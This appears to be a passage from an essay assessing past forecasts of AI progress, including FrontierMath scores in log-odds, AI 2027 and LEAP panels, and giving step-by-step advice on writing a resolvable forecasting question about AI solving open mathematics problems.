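At 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, something the scenario predicted for two years after publication would take two years and eight months. That error is small compared with some of the forecasts that were too slow. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, though its authors did the grading. He also points out that it described the outcome they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for AI becoming a superhuman programmer. Progress slower than the scenario therefore doesn't show that its authors' median forecasts were too early.

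### FrontierMath in log-odds

The FrontierMath forecasts were much further off than those in *AI 2027*. To see how surprising the scores were, we can convert them to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of problems solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and equal steps in log-odds produce small changes in the percentage near 0% and 100% and larger ones in the middle. This makes log-odds a more natural scale for extending a trend, because the projected score can never exceed 100%.

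| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 25% | −1.10 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| September 2026, at the rate of 2025 | About 54% | 0.17 |
| September 2026, as reported by Todd | 94% | 2.75 |

The log-odds of the score rose by 0.72 in 2025. Nine more months at that rate would have added 0.54, bringing the score to 54%. Reaching 94% required a rise of 3.13, almost six times as much.

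The scores are not strictly comparable, however, because the evaluators and versions of the test differ. The 25% is OpenAI's own result for o3, while the 40.7% comes from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was 18.7%. Starting from 18.7% instead of 25% raises the projection to about 61%.

In June 2026, Epoch AI also corrected errors in 42% of the problems. In the most extreme case, where none of those problems was solvable before the correction, a score of 40.7% on the old version would correspond to about 70% on the new one. Combined with the lower starting score, that would raise the projection to about 89%. The true effect was presumably much smaller, because not every error makes a problem unsolvable. Still, the gap between 54% and 94% probably overstates how much AI progress sped up.

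The surprise looks smaller on other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, stood at 154 in January 2026 and was growing by 15.5 points a year. At that rate it would have reached about 164 in early September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra used the index to forecast scores on FrontierMath. Her forecast of 169 for the index corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, which she lowered to perhaps 80% because progress usually slows near the top. That was also too low, but much closer than the roughly 59% that FrontierMath's own trend implied for the end of the year.

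### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames many of his errors on relying on old trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up further.

Forecasting halfway between two trends is sensible if both seem equally likely, and it looks like a bias only now that we know which one continued. This approach also can't fully explain the FrontierMath error, since the score rose much faster than it did in 2025. Across all subjects, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did no better than a simple extension of current trends, so relying less on trends might have made their other forecasts worse.

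Todd admits that his other mistake was thinking in percentage points. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to a rise from 2% to 4%, when a rise from 10% to 20% would have been much closer. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, compared with 0.81 for 10% to 20% and only 0.20 for 10% to 12%.

Extrapolating scores in a straight line instead of in log-odds matters most when scores are very low, and this mistake explains less of the underestimation than one might expect. Between 25% and 75%, the two methods give similar forecasts. For example, a straight line through the FrontierMath scores for 2024 and 2025 reaches 52% in September 2026, compared with 54% in log-odds. Even on MATH, where scores started low, Hypermind's forecasters seem not to have made this mistake. They expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% within a year, which would almost double the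 odds of a correct answer, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. Near the top of the scale, log-odds give lower forecasts than a straight line, because going from 80% to 90% is as large a step in log-odds as going from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasters relied on **base rates**, meaning how often similar things had happened before. LEAP's panelists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, we can compare the chance of another one with the panel's forecasts from August and September 2025:

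| By the end of | Chance from the base rate | LEAP experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

The panelists' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 match the base rate strikingly well, though this may be partly coincidence. They were forecasting what AI would do or substantially help with, while the base rate describes mathematicians working mostly without it. But AI had no record on such problems in 2025, so any other starting point would have been largely guesswork. Even a confirmed proof wouldn't show that a 10% forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Base rates are useful on other subjects too. Many of the rare events in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament didn't happen, and forecasters who ignored base rates would probably have done worse on them.

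Forecasters also **misjudged developers' incentives**. Some of AI Digest's respondents expected companies to hold back high scores on Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks similar reasoning may have lowered forecasts of OpenAI's risk level for weapons. But Epoch says this can't be the whole explanation, because the same argument applied to the cybersecurity and autonomy levels, which the median respondent correctly expected to rise. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents correctly expected companies to work hard to raise their scores, but overestimated how high the scores would be. Thinking about incentives can push a forecast in either direction. Only a few dozen respondents explained their reasoning.

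Finally, **the choice of benchmarks** may make low forecasts more likely. People tend to write questions about new benchmarks on which AI does badly but might soon improve. If the log-odds of a score p rise steadily, its yearly gain in percentage points is proportional to p(1 − p), so a score of 50% rises about five times as fast as a score of 5%. Many questions therefore open just before the fastest gains. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24% within two months of its publication, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

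But forecasters could have allowed for this, and some did. AI Digest's respondents mentioned the steep part of the curve when they overestimated SWE-bench Verified. The selection also has the opposite effect when nobody tries to improve a score, as happened with some of Metaculus's early questions. The choice of benchmarks still seems a better explanation than the use of percentage points, because it fits the contrast between large errors on individual benchmarks and the much steadier growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

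### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd ranked these groups by how well they had predicted the previous 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. He thinks company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

This is one participant's account, and he chose which questions to discuss. He judges that results so far are within his intervals for three of his LEAP forecasts and that two others were far too slow. But some of those three are for the end of 2026 and could still turn out wrong. The numbers in his March 2025 article weren't formal forecasts, as he says. He now judges about three of them on track and three or four too slow.

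The gap between superforecasters and experts is clearest in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where experts gave the AI results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Four related questions from one tournament are weak evidence of a lasting difference, and by 2026 the gap had shrunk or even reversed on some questions. In LEAP, for example, the superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour time horizon was two years earlier than the experts'. The public expected slower progress than both groups on that question and on FrontierMath, which supports the lower part of Todd's ranking.

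The tournament's results on climate technology had already suggested that the experts' lead on AI might reflect optimism more than knowledge. METR's trial also suggests this. The machine-learning experts' forecast was almost exactly as wrong as the economists', so knowing about AI doesn't seem to have helped. The programmers did somewhat better, perhaps because they knew their own projects. We would need more questions where AI progressed slowly to tell optimism from knowledge.

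Whether experts underestimated progress also depends partly on which experts made the forecasts. LEAP's experts were much less pessimistic about the Millennium Prize Problems than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey.

The case for company leaders is the weakest, because no one collected their forecasts systematically and observers can pick out the ones they remember. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". We can't infer from one good forecast how often Schmidt or other leaders were wrong.

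In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded a few months later that this wasn't true even at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. So 14 months after the forecast, AI was close to Amodei's number by Anthropic's own figures, and only at one of the companies most likely to reach it first.

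Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. Taking 18 months means progress at a third of the predicted pace, a larger error than the one in *AI 2027*. For longer forecasts, the rule allows a very wide range of dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Anthropic's definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other things. That forecast is still open, and stretching it by up to a factor of three would allow any date until about early 2031.

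## Writing a question about AI that can be resolved

The question "Will AI do research-level mathematics by the end of 2028?" has a deadline, but two mathematicians could agree on everything AI had done by then and still answer it differently. Turning it into a question an organiser can resolve takes about ten decisions, most of which involve trade-offs.

### Choose a claim and a measure

A question writer should start with the claim that the answer is meant to inform. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed LEAP's fourth survey around the claim that AI will speed up its own development so much that capabilities explode. Such questions are useful to people debating that claim, but less informative about anything else. A writer without a claim in mind can ask forecasters for one. In LEAP's first survey, panelists described AI's main limitations in their own words, and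 FRI turned their answers into a list of seven for the next survey.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast about mathematics for 2026 shows how a vague claim can be hard to resolve. On Planned Obsolescence, she had given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish. By August, AI had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it couldn't explain its work well enough to write the paper. She called the result ambiguous. She also called it "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Our example will therefore use the narrower claim that AI can find new mathematics without ideas from mathematicians, regardless of who writes it up.

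A question about AI progress in mathematics needs a measure that can still rise. FrontierMath scores have little room left to improve, and a question about whether AI will solve any open problem would resolve "yes" immediately. A count of AI's papers in leading journals could rise much further, but journals can take years to publish a paper and may change their rules on AI. A better measure is the number of problems AI solves from a fixed list of 50 open problems from different branches of mathematics, chosen by a panel of five mathematicians. Before publishing the list, the organiser can test the best public systems on it and replace any problems they solve.

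A public list of problems gives AI companies a target, so they may solve more of the listed problems than of similar unlisted ones. If the list is secret, the number solved might stay low only because nobody tried them.

### Fix the test

Question writers usually name a version of the test so that it stays the same while the question is open. LEAP's FrontierMath question, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, uses the problems as they stood in April 2025. If Epoch AI changes them, other than by adding a harder tier, FRI will pay for a test on the original set. But Epoch AI has since corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so under this rule FRI would pay for a test on the version that still has those errors. For our list, the panel should be able to correct mistakes but not replace a problem with an easier or harder one.

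The writer also has to decide on the harness, the number of attempts and the budget. AI Digest's 2026 survey, whose rules Manifold reproduces, limits spending on computing to what people would need in wages to do equally well. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 in wages, and AI solves six. The six cheapest tasks add up to $2,100. The rules add $600, the cost of the most expensive of those six, for each of the four unsolved tasks, which makes the limit $4,500.

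This rule is fair for tasks that people can already do, but nobody knows what it would cost people to solve an open problem. Our claim is about what AI can do at any price, so the question should allow any harness and any budget. Unlimited attempts are also reasonable, since mathematicians can discard failed ideas too. However, a developer could send the panel hundreds of doubtful proofs, so each developer may submit only two per problem.

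If AI companies claim to have solved 30 problems, and two referees each spend 20 hours checking every proof, the organiser needs 1,200 hours of expert work. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language much faster, and a mathematician then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. But requiring formal proofs would exclude some correct ones, so our question accepts either kind of check.

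Counting unreleased models gives the earliest evidence of what AI can do, but outsiders can't repeat the work. We can accept these models here because anyone can check a published proof. It is harder to verify how much people helped. Under the question's rules, people may choose the problem and edit the text but not suggest an approach, and the developer must publish every instruction it gave the system. Some companies may refuse to publish their instructions, and the count will then be too low.

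### Decide when the answer is due and who gives it

The deadline should apply to the achievement, with extra time to confirm it. AI Digest's 2026 survey allows late tests if the delay gives the model no unfair advantage. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems resolves "no" without a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, but it doesn't specify how long FRI should wait for one. Our question requires proofs to be public before January 1, 2029, and gives the panel until June 30 to check them.

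Metaculus' *Question template* has a place for a primary and a secondary source. If Epoch AI publishes no usable FrontierMath results, LEAP's rules call for at least three experts from outside the panel to judge the question, so that forecasters don't judge their own. For questions without good data, FRI plans to ask LEAP's panelists for their best estimate of the true value when the question comes due. That is cheaper, but the forecasters then help decide the answer.

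Some organisers use AI as a fallback judge. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* sets out a plan to give the wording of some questions to Anthropic's strongest model if the people who made the predictions didn't grade themselves, but suggests that a majority of three companies' models would be better. For our question, a model might have to judge its own developer's proofs, so the five mathematicians should decide by majority. None of them may forecast on the question or work for an AI company. On Metaculus, however, the site's administrators would have the final say.

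A broad annulment rule protects forecasters from unfair results, but it also lets an organiser avoid an embarrassing one. AI Digest's rules for the Epoch Capabilities Index let the resolver adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous if the meaning of the scores changes, which leaves much to one person's judgment. We can be stricter and annul our question only if the panel breaks up or discovers that people had solved more than five of the problems before the question opened.

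### Decide what to ask forecasters

Metaculus recommends leaving the range open if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall outside it. Our count can't be below 0 or above 50, so both ends can be closed. If we also ask when AI will have solved 25 of the problems, we should offer dates up to 2035 and let forecasters put some probability on "later". A question that offers ranges instead of a curve should specify which range includes each boundary value. In Manifold's market on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, "160-165" includes 160 but not 165.

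Forecasters also need a current starting value, and someone should check it. In a question about jobs, LEAP showed panelists a 2024 total of 4.53 million for a group of blue-collar occupations. The correct figure was 4.18 million, and the wrong one matched the white-collar total. Anyone who calculated growth from these totals would have got 11% instead of 2.7%, although LEAP also gave the correct percentage.

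The count in our question starts at zero by design, so forecasters can't infer the pace of progress from it. The organiser could take 50 similar problems that were open two years ago and report how many AI has solved since.

LEAP asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues have to fit a curve to estimate the rest of the distribution, and they warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. A sudden jump would fall in the tails, so our question also asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Giving five percentiles takes forecasters longer, and some may guess carelessly.

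Written reasons take even longer, but they can show whether people understood the question. FRI excluded a LEAP question about AI in schools from its analysis because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways. Before opening a question, an organiser can ask ten people what they think it means and how it should resolve in a few imagined cases.

### Test the draft against three outcomes

**AI takes a shortcut.** Suppose that in 2027 an AI system solves six of the problems within a day. Four were easy to disprove because their published statements left out a condition that specialists take for granted. The other two solutions were in a forgotten paper from 1974. Our draft question would count all six, although the AI found almost no new mathematics. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common failures. We can fix the question by requiring a solution to the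 corrected problem and excluding any problem that people had already solved.

**The proofs arrive late.** Suppose that on 20 December 2028 a company publishes proofs of 30 problems by an unreleased model. A computer confirms ten of them. By 30 June 2029, referees have accepted 12 of the others, rejected two and not finished checking six. The answer could be anything from 22 to 28, and our draft has no rule for choosing. We can extend the checking period to the end of 2029 and count any proofs still unconfirmed by then as failures. The question will resolve later and the count may still be slightly too low, but forecasters will know the rule in advance.

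**AI succeeds on problems outside the list.** AI could solve only four of the listed problems but also prove a famous conjecture that wasn't on the list and invent methods that mathematicians in many fields adopt. Most mathematicians would then say that AI does research-level mathematics, even though the count is only four. No change to the counting rules can fix this, so we need another question.

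With the first two repairs, the counting question looks like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | How many of 50 listed open mathematics problems will AI systems solve before January 1, 2029? |
| List | The problems that the panel published on February 1, 2027. The panel may correct mistakes, and a solution must then settle the corrected problem. A problem doesn't count if people solved it first. |
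| Systems | Any AI system, released or not, with any tools, number of attempts and budget. Each developer may submit two proofs per problem. |
| Human help | People may choose the problem and edit the text, but not suggest an approach. The developer must publish every instruction it gave the system. |
| Evidence | A proof made public before the deadline (UTC), which a proof-checking program or two referees confirm by December 31, 2029. Unconfirmed proofs count as failures. |
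| Decision | A majority of five mathematicians, none of whom forecast on this question or work for an AI company. If one leaves, the others choose a replacement. |
| Annulment | Only if the panel breaks up or finds that people had solved more than five of the problems before February 1, 2027. |
| Forecast | The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, from 0 to 50, with written reasons. |

The title no longer mentions "research-level mathematics". Metaculus advises against titles that are stronger or weaker than the criteria, and people often quote a forecast by its title alone.

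### Precise criteria or a judge

The third outcome is an example of what *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a misaligned question, in which the wording diverges from the intent. Broad criteria can stay closer to the intent, but someone has to interpret them. Rethink Priorities describes a bet from 2016 about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regularly selling something, so the bet needed an arbiter, who was chosen only after both sides knew what was at stake.

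*Systematizing Epistemics* describes a choice between writing the details in advance and stating principles, with a procedure for settling details when they come up. Many good questions do both, as LEAP's version of a Manifold (2025) question shows. The Manifold question requires only that someone solve a Millennium Prize Problem with "some AI assistance", so a mathematician who asked a chatbot to tidy up the references might qualify. LEAP's version depends first on a fact, whether the Clay Mathematics Institute has reported a solution. If people solved the problem with AI's help, five specialists then vote on one narrow point, whether AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

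For our third outcome, we can ask whether most of a larger panel of mathematicians will agree with this statement in January 2029: "Without mathematical ideas from people, AI can do research as good as a typical professor's in most branches of mathematics." Forecasters would then be predicting a vote, as with LEAP's question about rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far a forecast of a vote can be from a forecaster's own belief. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. They should then forecast

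0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

titotal suggests asking for both numbers. The organiser can score only the forecast of the vote, but the other number shows what people believe.

Metaculus recommends a similar approach for broad themes. A writer can ask about the United States' rank by GDP, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the level of public debt instead of asking whether the country will decline as a world power. For mathematics, we could ask about the count, the panel's vote and the date on which AI solves its 25th problem. If the count is low but the panel votes "yes", this would show that AI succeeded outside the list. However, the same surprises would affect many of these questions, and answering them all would take forecasters more time.

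Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because a probability alone doesn't show a decision-maker whether a particular action would change it. A research funder could ask how many problems AI will solve if the funder spends $10 million on translating mathematics into formal language, and how many if it doesn't. The organiser would annul the question whose condition isn't met. The two forecasts might still differ for reasons other than the money, since the funder may be more likely to spend it if AI is already doing well.

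### Choose and combine forecasters

Earlier exercises give no strong reason to rely on one kind of forecaster, so an organiser should look for people who are likely to make different mistakes. The formula given earlier for correlated questions also applies to equally accurate forecasters whose errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five forecasts has 60% of one forecaster's error variance, compared with 52.5% for 20 forecasts and 50.5% for 100, so adding more people of the same kind hardly helps beyond about 20. Averaging two large groups reduces the share to 35% if errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group but only 0.2 between them.

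To find people who disagree, LEAP asked the experts it invited to name two people they would probably agree with and two they would probably disagree with. Even so, 28% of those who answered the first survey had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Among those who answered, 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI's weighting reduced both differences.

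Staff at AI companies may already know that an unreleased model has solved some of our 50 problems. Several LEAP panelists skip questions they have inside information about. This makes comparisons between groups fairer, but it leaves out some of the best evidence. Our organiser could instead accept insiders' forecasts and report them separately.

How to combine the forecasts depends on whether they are too narrow. Suppose one person spreads probability evenly from 0 to 20 problems and another from 30 to 50. Averaging their probabilities gives an 80% interval from 4 to 46, while averaging their percentiles gives one from 17 to 33, which leaves out most of what either person expects. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasters produces a miscalibrated result. But forecasters have often been overconfident about AI, so the wider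 interval seems safer here.

AI systems are now worth including as forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialised AI systems match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. General-purpose models are about six months behind. An organiser should treat several AI systems as one group, because systems built on similar models are likely to make similar mistakes.

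Our question is much harder for AI forecasting systems than an ordinary one, partly because it is about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The blog offers two explanations for such low forecasts. The forecasts may share one large error that won't necessarily continue, or starting from base rates may work worse for AI than for other subjects. Telling a system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't solve this. FRI's researchers told the blog that the system then raises its forecasts on every AI question without working out what that progress would lead to.

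AI systems may also do badly on conditional questions like the funder's. FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and it is preparing a new test. To study cause and effect, its researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and continue playing.

We know almost nothing about how accurately AI systems forecast decades ahead. Researchers mostly test short-range forecasts because they don't want to wait for the answers. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but people made those forecasts. Ideally, researchers would remove everything an AI system knows about recent decades and ask it to predict them, but they would have to be sure they had removed everything. In the meantime, an organiser can check whether a system contradicts itself.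 For example, it shouldn't give AI a higher chance of solving 25 of our problems by 2028 than by 2035, though it could pass this test and still be wrong about both dates.
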